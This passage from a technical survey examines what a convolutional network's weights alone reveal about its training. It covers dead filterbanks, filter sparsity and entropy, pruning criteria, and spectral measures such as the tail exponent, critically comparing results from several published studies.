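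| SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 88.2% | 0% | 62.6% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 78.2% | 23% | 52.9% |
| Adam, no penalty | 3% | 89.0% | 0% | 59.7% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 88.8% | 3% | 63.8% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 71% | 89.5% | 47% | 63.4% |

The gap between weight decay and L2 fits the calculation above. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2019) provides further support by also testing AMSGrad, a version of Adam that doesn't let the running average in the division fall. With the same L2 setting on CIFAR-100, AMSGrad left 20% of the filterbanks dead, compared with 47% for Adam.

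L2 can't be the whole explanation, because Adam with weight decay still left 40% of filters dead on CIFAR-10. Mehta and colleagues found that Adam learned more selective channels in the later layers but couldn't explain why. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that Adam takes very large steps when a noisy gradient follows a run of tiny ones, which could push a channel into the region where ReLU outputs zero.

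Training records can be misleading here. The "weight_decay" setting of PyTorch's standard Adam applies L2 regularization, while AdamW applies true weight decay.

### Batch size, network size and task difficulty

Smaller batches left more filterbanks dead. On CIFAR-100 with Adam and L2, the share of dead filterbanks fell from 57% with batches of 20 images to 29% with batches of 160, for the same number of training steps. Mehta and colleagues explain that a large batch is more likely to include an image that activates a selective channel. If a channel responds to 1% of images, it receives a gradient from 18% of 20-image batches and 80% of 160-image batches.

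Network size also had a strong effect. The table shows the same design at three widths on CIFAR-10, with the number of live filterbanks calculated from the published shares.

| Width | Filterbanks | Dead | Live | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,856 | 70% | about 560 | 89.5% |
| About half | 960 | 51% | about 470 | 89.0% |
| About a quarter | 480 | 23% | about 370 | 86.6% |

The full network has almost four times as many filterbanks as the smallest but only about 1.5 times as many live ones. This is the study's best evidence that dead filterbanks reflect spare capacity. *Measuring Dead Directions* also supports this with a case where the spare capacity was known. A small network with 12 channels per layer learned to imitate one with four, and its spare channels died.

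Networks trained on harder tasks had fewer dead filterbanks. With Adam and L2, about 70% of filterbanks were dead on CIFAR-10, 47% on CIFAR-100 and almost none on ImageNet. The ImageNet runs also used a lower learning rate, larger batches and far fewer epochs, so difficulty may not account for the whole drop. A more controlled test used computer-drawn objects from 30 classes and changed only the background. In that test, 70% of filterbanks were dead with plain backgrounds and 57% with cluttered ones.

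VGG-16, trained with Adam and the same L2 setting of 0.0001, lost a larger share of its filterbanks than the seven-layer network. Mehta and colleagues describe 70–80% of its 4,224 filterbanks as removable on the two CIFAR sets, although the range in their detailed results is slightly wider.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10: removable | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: removable | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
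| 40 | 86% | 92.8% | 76% | 70.8% |
| 80 | 84% | 93.0% | 69% | 71.9% |
| 160 | 83% | 93.5% | 69% | 72.2% |

Most of the removable filterbanks were in the deep layers. On CIFAR-10, only about five of the 512 filterbanks in each of the last two layers were still in use. On ImageNet, 292 of the 4,224 filterbanks, or about 7%, were removable.

### Gradient noise as another cause

Zhou and colleagues questioned whether training removes the filterbanks a network doesn't need. They trained ResNets and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in several rounds, raising the learning rate at the start of each round. Dead filterbanks appeared only from the second round onward. To test whether training was selecting unimportant filterbanks, they shuffled the trained weights within each layer before the second round. Many filterbanks still died, even though the shuffling had destroyed whatever they had learned.

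The result counts against the idea that training picks out useless filterbanks. It is weaker evidence against Mehta and colleagues' explanation, which requires only that a channel rarely activates, because a shuffled channel can also rarely activate.

Zhou and colleagues attribute dead filters to noise in the gradient, which varies from batch to batch. In their simplified model, the expected chance that a channel activates falls at each step by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate divided by the square of the scale. A high learning rate after a restart is therefore especially harmful, because the first round of training has already made the scales small. The same can happen when someone fine-tunes a finished network on new images.

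Gradient noise can deactivate a live channel but can't reactivate a dead one, because a dead channel has no gradient and so no noise. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested this with a small fully connected network. Far fewer units stayed dead when they added artificial noise to every weight, including those of dead units, than when they added it only to the weights of live units.

Noise can also shrink weights without ReLU. If each step multiplies a weight by either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the expected weight doesn't change, but one step of each kind leaves 99% of the weight, and 50 of each leave 61%. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove that noise of this kind can draw a unit's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, or make two units identical. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, higher learning rates usually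 left fewer distinct, active units.

Noise and selectivity can both contribute to dead filterbanks. Under either explanation, small batches should produce more of them, and the penalty helps shrink channels that have become inactive.

### What the number of dead filterbanks shows about size

The number of dead filterbanks depends on the optimizer as well as on spare capacity. In the seven-layer comparison, SGD and Adam both reached 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but SGD left no filterbanks dead and Adam left 71% dead. Both networks had the same design and task, so a low number of dead filterbanks is not evidence that a network is the right size.

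A high number doesn't prove that the network began with too many filterbanks either. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which it could only memorise. It succeeded for four rounds while more and more filterbanks died, then failed in the fifth because too few working ones were left.

Dead filters can have little effect on accuracy when a network is trained on ordinary labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 for five rounds with an initial learning rate of 0.2, after which inactive channels accounted for 31.6% of its computation. A modified normalization that lets inactive channels revive cut this to 5.3%, but accuracy rose only from 94.10% to 94.29%. Chen and colleagues found a benefit from losing units, as networks that spent longer at a high learning rate had fewer distinct units and were more accurate after the rate fell.

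Architecture also affects how many filters are dead. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) found that inactive units built up in the deepest blocks of one convolutional design trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging each channel before the final layers largely prevented this.

A user who finds many dead filterbanks should compare the network with others trained with the same optimizer, penalty and batch size. Having 40% of filterbanks dead is much more unusual after training with SGD and a mild penalty than after Adam with L2. When the training settings are unknown, the number of dead filterbanks still shows how much of the finished network is in use. Dead filterbanks are safe to remove whatever caused them. When Mehta and colleagues removed the 292 dead filterbanks from their ImageNet VGG-16, its error went from 29.93% to 29.91%.

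## Finding redundant filters and judging whether a network is too large

A network with no dead filterbanks can still be larger than its task needs, because working filterbanks can duplicate one another. Evidence of this in the weights comes from sparsity (S) and variance entropy (H), which describe whole layers, and from scores developed in pruning research, which rank the filterbanks within a layer.

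### Oversized networks compared with ImageNet classifiers

Gavrikov and Keuper trained 17 network designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same settings. CIFAR-100 is the harder task because it divides the same number of images into 100 classes instead of 10. They compared these networks with the ImageNet classifiers in their collection.

The CIFAR networks had more near-zero filters on average, and the share rose with depth. H fell with depth in all the classifiers, but faster in the CIFAR networks, where it came close to 0 in some deep layers. On both measures, the CIFAR-10 networks were further from the ImageNet classifiers than the CIFAR-100 networks were.

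The reason for counting the CIFAR networks as oversized, that smaller versions did almost as well, holds better for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100.

| Network | 3×3 filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | 303,296 | 92.58% | 70.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,220,800 | 92.92% | 72.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,257,664 | 93.78% | 74.15% |
| ResNet-152 | 3,289,280 | 93.49% | 74.72% |
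| ResNet-9 | 729,280 | 94.79% | 75.59% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7,232 | 93.76% | 75.20% |

ResNet-152 has almost 11 times as many 3×3 filters as ResNet-14. It is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10, where retraining ResNet-9 with different random seeds changes accuracy by up to 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100 it is 4 points more accurate. ResNet-14 also classified only 93.3% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly, compared with 98.8% for ResNet-152, so the smaller network probably had too little capacity for that dataset.

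ResNet-9, which has fewer but wider layers, beat all the deeper ResNets on both tasks, so even CIFAR-100 did not need a network as deep as ResNet-152. MobileNetV2 did well with very few 3×3 filters because most of its weights are in 1×1 layers, so the number of 3×3 filters is a poor measure of network size.

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is well controlled. The designs, settings and number of images were the same, so the difference in the filters must come from the images and their labels. The comparison with ImageNet is less controlled because those classifiers came from public sources and were trained differently. Weight decay could matter, since the CIFAR networks used 0.01, whereas 0.0001 is common for ImageNet ResNets. Some of the extra near-zero filters may therefore reflect the training settings instead of the size of the networks.

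The published comparison also pools networks of all sizes, so it shows the effect of an easier task but not of a larger network. Someone could use the released filters to measure the effect of size by comparing S and H in ResNet-14 and ResNet-152 trained on the same images.

Some near-zero filters are normal. Gavrikov and Keuper found them in ImageNet classifiers too and called this "natural" sparsity, because they did not consider most of those models oversized.

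### What an entropy near zero means for a layer

When H is close to 0, every filter is roughly the layer's average filter M plus some amount of a single pattern V. If cᵢⱼ is the amount for input channel j and output channel i, the filter is

Fᵢⱼ = M + cᵢⱼV

and, because convolution is linear, the output channel is

Yᵢ = M ∗ (X₁ + X₂ + …) + cᵢ₁(V ∗ X₁) + cᵢ₂(V ∗ X₂) + …

The layer could therefore apply V once to each input channel, combine the results with a 1×1 layer, and add the convolution of M with the sum of the inputs. A layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2,359,296 weights. This form would need 262,144 weights for the 1×1 layer and two 3×3 patterns, about a ninth as many.

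This is real spare capacity, but it doesn't mean that any filterbank is redundant. Suppose a layer has two input and two output channels, with filterbanks (V, V) and (V, −V). All four filters have the same shape apart from sign, so H is 0. But the first filterbank responds to the sum of the inputs and the second to their difference. The two are orthogonal, so deleting either would lose information.

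Gavrikov and Keuper interpret an H near 0 as a sign that the network is "saturated" and produces only scaled versions of the same filters. They base this on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task alone. They suggest that, for any design, a certain number of filters is enough for a given set of images, and filters beyond this number degenerate. They conclude that very sparse networks are probably too large and could be pruned, but they did not prune any to check.

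### Three ways to score filterbanks

To find removable channels, one compares whole filterbanks, treating each as one long vector. There are three common ways to score such vectors.

The simplest score is the norm, or length, of a filterbank's weights, on the assumption that a filterbank with small weights contributes little. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2017) used the sum of the absolute weights, which is one kind of norm.

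Yang He and colleagues (2019), in *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median*, argued that removing the shortest filterbanks works only if lengths vary widely within a layer and the shortest are close to zero. They proposed instead removing the filterbanks nearest the layer's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, because the remaining filterbanks can best replace those. In practice, one can add up each filterbank's distances to all the others and remove the filterbanks with the lowest totals.

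The third score is the cosine between two filterbanks, which the orthogonality measure also uses.

Three vectors of two numbers each are enough to make the scores disagree:

| Filterbank | Length | Total distance to the other two | Highest cosine with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (4, 0) | 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1, with b |
| b = (8, 0) | 8 | 4 + 8.5 = 12.5 | 1, with a |
| c = (0, 3) | 3 | 5 + 8.5 = 13.5 | 0 |

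Pruning by length would remove c, while pruning by distance would remove a, which is the geometric median in this example. Comparing the filterbanks by cosine identifies a and b as duplicates. Removing c would be a mistake, because it is the only filterbank that responds to the second number.

Length is especially unreliable when batch normalization follows the layer. Doubling c to (0, 6) would make a the shortest filterbank, but the network would behave the same because normalization cancels the factor of two.

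The cosine has weaknesses too, since two filterbanks with a cosine of 1 may not be redundant. They give the same response after normalization, but each channel then has its own learned scale and shift. If the scales are positive and the ratio of shift to scale is the same in both, the channels after ReLU are multiples of each other. One can then delete the first channel and add its next-layer weights, suitably rescaled, to those of the second. If the ratios differ, the channels become active at different response strengths, and the network may need both.

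A cosine of −1 between two filterbanks does not indicate redundancy when ReLU follows. One might respond to dark-to-light edges and the other to light-to-dark edges, and ReLU would keep a different half of the responses in each case. Orthogonality ignores the sign, so it counts such a pair as completely overlapping.

Computing cosines between pairs of filters also doesn't reveal when one filter is a linear combination of several others. Among (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the highest cosine is 0.71, even though the third vector is the sum of the first two.

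### Whether the scores pick the right filterbanks

Li and colleagues pruned filterbanks by norm, which cut the computation of a VGG-16 by up to 34% and of a ResNet-110 by up to 38% on CIFAR-10. Retraining brought the accuracy back close to its original level. This shows that the networks could be smaller, but not that the norm identified the right filterbanks, because retraining might have repaired the damage from a poor choice.

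In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) randomly removed 25% to 50% of the filterbanks from VGG-16 and ResNet-50, then retrained the networks. The retrained networks performed as well as those pruned with the leading criteria of the time. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the networks' plasticity, meaning that the remaining filterbanks can compensate for the lost ones.

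In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained the smaller designs produced by pruning from new random weights. For the methods they tested that remove whole channels, this worked at least as well as retraining the surviving weights, so the smaller design mattered more than which trained filterbanks it had kept.

A filterbank's norm gives some indication of how much the network depends on it. Li and colleagues found that removing the filterbanks with the smallest norms from VGG-16 did less harm in most layers than removing random ones. But this advantage is of little use to someone who intends to retrain the network anyway, and someone with only the weight file can't measure it.

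Agreement among several scores may not make a filterbank's low ranking more trustworthy. In *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2021) found that several widely used criteria rank a layer's filterbanks almost identically. They trace this to the weights of well-trained layers, which roughly follow a bell curve.

A short calculation shows why norm and geometric median should agree in such a layer. The squared distance between filterbanks a and b is

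|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2|a||b| cos(a, b)

Vectors with many unrelated entries have cosines near 0, so the last term almost disappears. A filterbank with a smaller norm is then closer to all the others, and the two scores rank the filterbanks in the same order. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, and a filterbank on which they disagree strongly may be more interesting. The scores disagreed in the example above because a and b were parallel.

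Huang and colleagues also found that some criteria score filterbanks so similarly that the scores barely separate redundant ones from useful ones. A ranking also always has a bottom quarter, even in a layer where every filterbank is necessary. The number of near-exact duplicates is a better guide than the ranking to whether a network is too large, and duplicates are easy to confirm when their shifts and scales also match.

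### Eight shapes in place of thousands

Filters can also have little variety because the task doesn't require more. The clearest examples are the ConvNeXt networks mentioned earlier, whose depthwise filters reduce to about eight shapes. According to the master key filters hypothesis, depthwise filters tend toward the same general set of shapes regardless of the images, task or architecture.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee and colleagues looked for the smallest such set. They collected 7×7 depthwise filters from public networks, then centred them and scaled them to unit length. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to reduce each filter's 49 weights to one number between 0 and 1. They turned 50 evenly spaced numbers back into filters, which gave 50 candidate shapes.

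Next, they replaced every filter in a trained network with its closest match. If x is a candidate with an average of zero and unit length, the best approximation of a filter y is

ax + b, where a = x · y and b is the average of y

The closest candidate is the one with the largest absolute value of a. They removed candidates from the set one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced ConvNeXtV2-Tiny's accuracy the least. Accuracy did not drop much until about eight remained. A second search, with extra candidates close to the ten best, produced the final eight.

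The table gives ImageNet accuracy without retraining for the largest ConvNeXtV2 and for HorNet-Small, a network of another design that also uses depthwise filters.

| Shapes available | ConvNeXtV2-Huge | HorNet-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| 50 evenly spaced | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| 25 evenly spaced | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| 10 evenly spaced | 2.0% | 70.5% |
| 8 from the search | 82.8% | 78.1% |

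ConvNeXtV2-Huge kept most of its accuracy with eight well-chosen shapes but lost it with ten evenly spaced ones. The choice of shapes can therefore matter more than their number, and H can't be used to identify them. The search for these eight also relied on measuring accuracy, so no one could have found them from the weights alone.

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the eight learned shapes with formulas from scale-space theory, which describes images at different levels of blur. Four filters take the difference between neighbouring pixels, slightly off-centre to the left, right, top or bottom. Two take wider, centred differences, one horizontal and one vertical. The seventh sharpens the image and the eighth blurs it.

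The best version of these formulas gave a ConvNeXtV2-Tiny only 65.7% accuracy without retraining. With the eight formula filters fixed and the other weights trained for 300 epochs, accuracy averaged 82.5% over three runs, compared with 82.8% for a network that learned all its depthwise filters. Fixing the eight learned shapes instead gave 82.7%.

The network's other weights, however, came from earlier training on filling in hidden parts of images, and Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to decide which of the eight filters went where. The placement may not matter much. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues moved depthwise filters from one ConvNeXt-Tiny to another and froze them. Shuffling the filters across all the layers lowered accuracy only from 86.9% to 86.2%.

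This network, like the earlier one with eight rescaled shapes, would look poor in a weight-only check despite its accuracy. With exact copies of eight filters, H can't exceed log₁₀ 7 = 0.845. Using the eight filters unevenly would lower H further, and Lindeberg and colleagues assigned the blur to 4,176 of the 6,624 filters.

### What differs for depthwise filters

In a regular layer, each filter's shape determines which pattern the layer detects, and its magnitude and sign determine how one input channel affects one output channel. A depthwise layer has only one filter per channel, and a 1×1 layer after it mixes the channels. For 64 input and 64 output channels, a regular 3×3 layer has 36,864 weights, while a depthwise layer followed by a 1×1 layer has 576 + 4,096 = 4,672.

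Limiting the depthwise filters to eight shapes leaves most of the network free to learn, because the 6,624 depthwise filters of ConvNeXtV2-Tiny have only 324,576 weights, about 1% of the network's roughly 28 million. Babaiee and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce parameters or computation. Their result shows that the network needs few filter shapes, but not that it is too large.

The ConvNeXt experiments did not test regular 3×3 layers, but the equation for a layer with H near 0 suggests that their findings may also apply to those layers. Such a layer amounts to a depthwise layer with one shape, followed by a 1×1 layer. It could do everything the network needs at that depth, even if storing the same shape thousands of times makes it inefficient.

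### "Could be smaller" and "badly trained"

A network is too large if a smaller one would be as accurate on the same task, and badly trained if better training would make it more accurate. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-152 is too large, so it wastes memory and computing time. But it is a good classifier, with 93.49% accuracy, and someone who has already downloaded it may have no reason to replace it.

Gavrikov and Keuper call layers that result from either condition "degenerated," but they also report many degenerated filters in large networks that perform well. Finding such filters therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is low. For the chest X-ray ResNet-50 described earlier, we can't tell from the weights alone which condition applies.

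Pruning can test whether a network is too large, but judging how well it was trained requires comparing its accuracy with the best that others have reached using the same design and data. Spare capacity isn't always wasted, since adversarial training can use it.

### Whether degenerated networks transfer worse to new tasks

Many people download a network to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own, usually smaller, set of images. Gavrikov and Keuper state that degenerated filters make a network less suitable for this, but their evidence consists of filter statistics. They report no fine-tuning experiment that compares degenerated networks with sound ones.

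The claim is plausible for dead filterbanks, which rarely recover and so leave fewer channels for fine-tuning. It is less convincing for near-zero filters in a live channel. The gradient of such a filter depends on its input channel and the error at its output, not on the filter's size, so new images can make it grow again. An oversized network may also have plenty of working filters left.

The closest experiment is in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*. Babaiee and colleagues split ImageNet into man-made and natural classes, trained networks on the man-made half, then froze the filters and reused them on the natural half. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost no accuracy when they transferred only its depthwise filters. For ResNets, they transferred every convolution layer, and ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of the accuracy it reached when trained directly on the natural classes. The deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152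 also kept most of their accuracy, while ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less.

On this evidence, larger networks transfer better, which seems to conflict with the view that excess size is harmful. But Babaiee and colleagues did not measure S or H, and ImageNet is hard enough that these ResNets may not have been oversized. A simpler explanation for the gap is that only the final classification layer can adapt when all the convolution layers are frozen. That layer receives 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and the deeper versions, compared with 512 in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, so it has many more features to use.

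A researcher could test this directly by fine-tuning several networks of the same design and similar ImageNet accuracy, but different S and H, on the same new tasks and checking whether the degenerated ones did worse. Varying the weight decay during the first training would be one way to produce networks with different S and H. Until someone runs such a test, ordinary accuracy is a better basis for choosing between pretrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues, cited by Babaiee and colleagues, found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better, though not for every architecture and task.

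## Measuring the spectrum of a layer's weight matrix

Comparing filterbanks in pairs can miss a filterbank that is a combination of several others. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which together form the layer's spectrum, reflect such combinations because they describe all the filterbanks at once. The best-known summary of a spectrum, the tail exponent, has published ranges for well-trained layers, but the evidence for those ranges comes mostly from language models.

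### Turning a four-dimensional array into a matrix

Martin and colleagues describe three ways to get singular values from a convolution layer's four-dimensional weight array. The first makes a separate matrix from the weights at each position in the filter, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, so 3×3 filters give nine matrices. The second flattens the whole array into a single matrix. The third applies a Fourier transform, which gives the singular values of the convolution itself if the image edges wrap around.

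They call the Fourier method mathematically sound but expensive, and flattening ambiguous. They chose one matrix per position because it was fastest. For the example layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, the options look like this:

| Form | Matrices | Size | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per filter position | 9 | 128 × 64 | 64 each |
| Flattened, one row per filterbank | 1 | 128 × 576 | 128 |
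| Flattened, one column per input channel | 1 | 1,152 × 64 | 64 |
| Fourier transform, 32×32 images | 1,024 | 128 × 64 | 64 each |
| Table for variance entropy | 1 | 8,192 × 9 | 9 |

The table used for variance entropy shows how varied the filters' shapes are, while the other forms show how the layer mixes channels. For example, the filterbanks (V, V) and (V, −V) from the previous section have a variance entropy of 0, but as rows of a flattened matrix they give two equal singular values, the most even spectrum possible.

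A convolutional layer's singular values depend on how its weights are arranged into a matrix. Suppose a layer has two input channels, one output channel, and filters with two positions, left and right. Its output adds the left pixel of input 1 to the right pixel of input 2. The per-position matrices are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a singular value of 1. Flattened into one row, the weights become (1, 0, 0, 1), with a single singular value of 1.41. With one column per input channel, they form a 2×2 identity matrix, with two singular values of 1. Results are therefore comparable only between layers reshaped the same way.

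### Spectral norm, stable rank and the tail exponent

The spectral measures use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weights reshaped into a matrix with at least as many rows as columns. These eigenvalues, written λ, are the squares of W's singular values. Unlike the calculation for variance entropy, this one doesn't subtract column averages first. A toy spectrum with eigenvalues 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 can illustrate each measure.

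The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here √8, or about 2.83. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The spectral norm of a reshaped weight matrix isn't generally the same as the convolution's, but it can be used to bound it. *Fantastic Four* (2019) reshapes the weights into four different matrices and proves that the convolution's norm is at most √(hw) times the smallest of the four matrices' spectral norms, where h and w are the height and width of the filters. For 3×3 filters, this factor is 3.

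The stable rank measures how many directions the matrix uses to a substantial extent:

stable rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M) / λ_max

The toy spectrum has a stable rank of 19 / 8 = 2.375. The stable rank is 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates and M when all M eigenvalues are equal. Random weights give a value in between that depends on the shape of the matrix. In the example layer, random weights give about 23 for each per-position matrix, 60 for the matrix with one row per filterbank and 43 for the matrix with one column per input channel.

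The tail exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. It assumes that, above some cutoff λ_min, the density of eigenvalues follows a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

If α is 2, doubling λ divides the density by 4, and if α is 4, by 16. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The maximum likelihood estimate from the n eigenvalues at or above the cutoff is

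α = 1 + n / (ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λ_n/λ_min))

With a cutoff of 1, the logarithms for the toy spectrum are 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.61 and 2.08, which sum to 5.48. So α is 1 + 5 / 5.48 = 1.91. Moving the cutoff changes the answer a great deal:

| Cutoff | Eigenvalues used | α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.26 |

WeightWatcher, the tool that Martin and colleagues used, picks the cutoff that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. For the toy spectrum, this gap is 0.27 at a cutoff of 1 and 0.25 at a cutoff of 2, so WeightWatcher would pick 2, which gives an α of 2.48. With only five eigenvalues, this difference in fit is too small to be meaningful, yet the choice of cutoff changes α by more than 0.5.

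The weighted α is the average of α × log λ_max over all layers, so it combines the exponent with the size of the weights. With base-10 logarithms, the toy layer would contribute 1.91 × 0.90 = 1.73. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten leaves its α and stable rank unchanged, but multiplies λ_max by 100 and adds 2α to the layer's contribution.

The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization gives a reason to expect α to be related to training. Random weights have eigenvalues within a known range, with no heavy tail. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) summarises the theory's account of what happens as training proceeds. A few eigenvalues first leave this range, then stand clearly apart from it, and finally the whole tail stretches into an approximate power law. The stage after that is "rank collapse". A smaller α should therefore mean a better-trained layer, up to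 a point.

### Ranking networks that are all well trained

Martin and colleagues compared these measures with the published accuracy of public ImageNet classifiers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit on each measure accounts for. For the spectral norm, the measure is the logarithm of the norm, averaged over all layers.

| Series | Networks | Spectral norm | Weighted α |
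|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, second collection | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Lower values of both measures went with higher accuracy in every series, and the weighted α tracked accuracy more closely in the two ResNet series. But the networks in each series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ResNets are more accurate, so counting layers would also rank the five ResNets correctly.

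In a wider analysis of 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, the weighted α ranked the networks better than the spectral norm in 16, worse in 8 and equally well in 3, as measured by Kendall's τ. For ShuffleNets, the spectral norm had a τ of 0.09 and the weighted α 0.85. For ResNets trained on bird photographs, the spectral norm ranked every pair correctly, while the weighted α had a τ of −0.33, worse than guessing. Martin and colleagues excluded one series because it showed no trend with the norms, and two EfficientNets because they looked like outliers, so the overall results may be somewhat too favourable.

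More seriously, the result did not hold for newer weights. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, first with the old weight files and then with those that torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offered in May 2026. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy, where −1 means that a lower value always went with a more accurate network.

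| Networks | Weight files | Spectral norm | Weighted α | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Old | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| ResNet | Current | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| RegNet | Current | 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| ConvNeXt | Current | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Three families pooled | Old | −0.89 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Eight families pooled | Current | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Among the ConvNeXts, the weighted α ranked the networks in exactly the wrong order. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have optimised current weights so finely that the weights are over-regularised. Most families have only a handful of networks, so the correlation within each family is rough, but the pooled correlation also has the wrong sign. Someone using the weighted α to choose between recent classifiers could easily pick the worse one.

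### Separating well-trained from poorly trained networks

Norms are least reliable for telling poorly trained models from well-trained ones, which is the main purpose of a weight-only check. Martin and colleagues' main example compares two OpenAI language models with the same architecture. GPT was trained on poor data, and GPT2-small on much better data. The average logarithm of the spectral norm was 1.72 for GPT and 2.54 for GPT2-small, the reverse of the order expected if smaller norms meant better training.

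The weighted α also includes the size of the weights, so it ranked the two models wrongly too, at 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Only the plain average of α ranked them correctly. α reached 12 in some layers of GPT but did not exceed 6 in any layer of GPT2-small.

The weighted α was better than the plain average at ranking good networks, but worse at detecting a bad one. Someone checking a downloaded network would therefore need to know whether it was well trained before choosing which measure to trust.

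The only convolutional example is a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, before and after compression. The original was slightly more accurate (91.45% compared with 91.02%) and had the lower average α, as the theory predicts. Its spectral norms were larger, which would wrongly suggest that it was the worse network. But two of its layers had an α far above 6, while none of the compressed network's layers did. Martin and colleagues conclude that those two layers were undertrained and that compression improved them. The evidence is thin, because a difference of 0.43 points on 10,000 test images could be mostly chance, and compression did not make the network more accurate even though it eliminated the very high α values.

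### The ranges for undertrained and overfitted layers

Papers that use WeightWatcher disagree on which values of α indicate good training. Martin and colleagues expect an α of 2 to 4 in well-trained networks and treat values far above 6 as a sign of undertraining or a poor fit. *SETOL* (2025), which develops a theory behind the tool, counts any α from 2 to 6 as well fitted. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) sets the upper limit at 4.

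| Source | α below 2 | α from 2 to 4 | α from 4 to 6 | α above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | Not classed as a fault | Well trained | No verdict | Undertrained or poorly fitted |
| *SETOL* | Overfitted | Well fitted | Well fitted | Underfitted |
| *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* | Overfitted | Well regularized | Undertrained | Undertrained |

A layer with an α of 5 could thus pass or fail depending on which paper's range is used. Even good convolutional networks have layers outside these ranges. In VGG networks, α rose from about 2 in the first convolution layers to about 5 in the last. In some DenseNet layers it reached about 8, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the architecture has too many connections for its layers to be well optimised. They may be right, but these DenseNets are standard ImageNet classifiers and work despite the high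 α.

The lower limit also flags many ordinary layers. Among nearly 10,000 weight matrices from public networks, α was between 2 and 4 for 70–80% and below 2 for 10–20%. If every value below 2 meant overfitting, about one layer in seven would be overfitted in networks that people use successfully.

*SETOL* supports its α ranges with two large language models. Every layer of Falcon-40b had an α between 2 and 6, while many layers of Llama-65b were above 6 and a few were below 2. *SETOL* suggests that the layers below 2 were compensating for those that had failed to learn. This is a hypothesis, and the α values alone can't establish that Llama-65b performed worse because of them.

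A more direct test is to change α and measure the effect on accuracy. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) did this for a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits. With ordinary training, α in the first layer was below 2 for most of the run. Adding a step that pushed α toward 2 in every layer left test accuracy about the same or slightly lower, so an α below 2 was not reducing accuracy, at least in this network. None of these tests used convolution layers, and the ranges remain poorly supported for image classifiers.

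### Stable rank when the images are noisy

The stable rank has a clearer connection to what a network has learned, though so far only in very simple cases. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer convolutional networks with a fixed second layer. They reduced images of handwritten digits to 20 principal components, then surrounded each image with patches of random noise.

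As they increased the noise, the rank of the images rose sharply, but the rank of the trained filters stayed near 20. (They counted only eigenvalues at least one hundredth as large as the largest.) CIFAR-10 images gave a similar result. The filters had evidently adapted to the objects and very little to the background.

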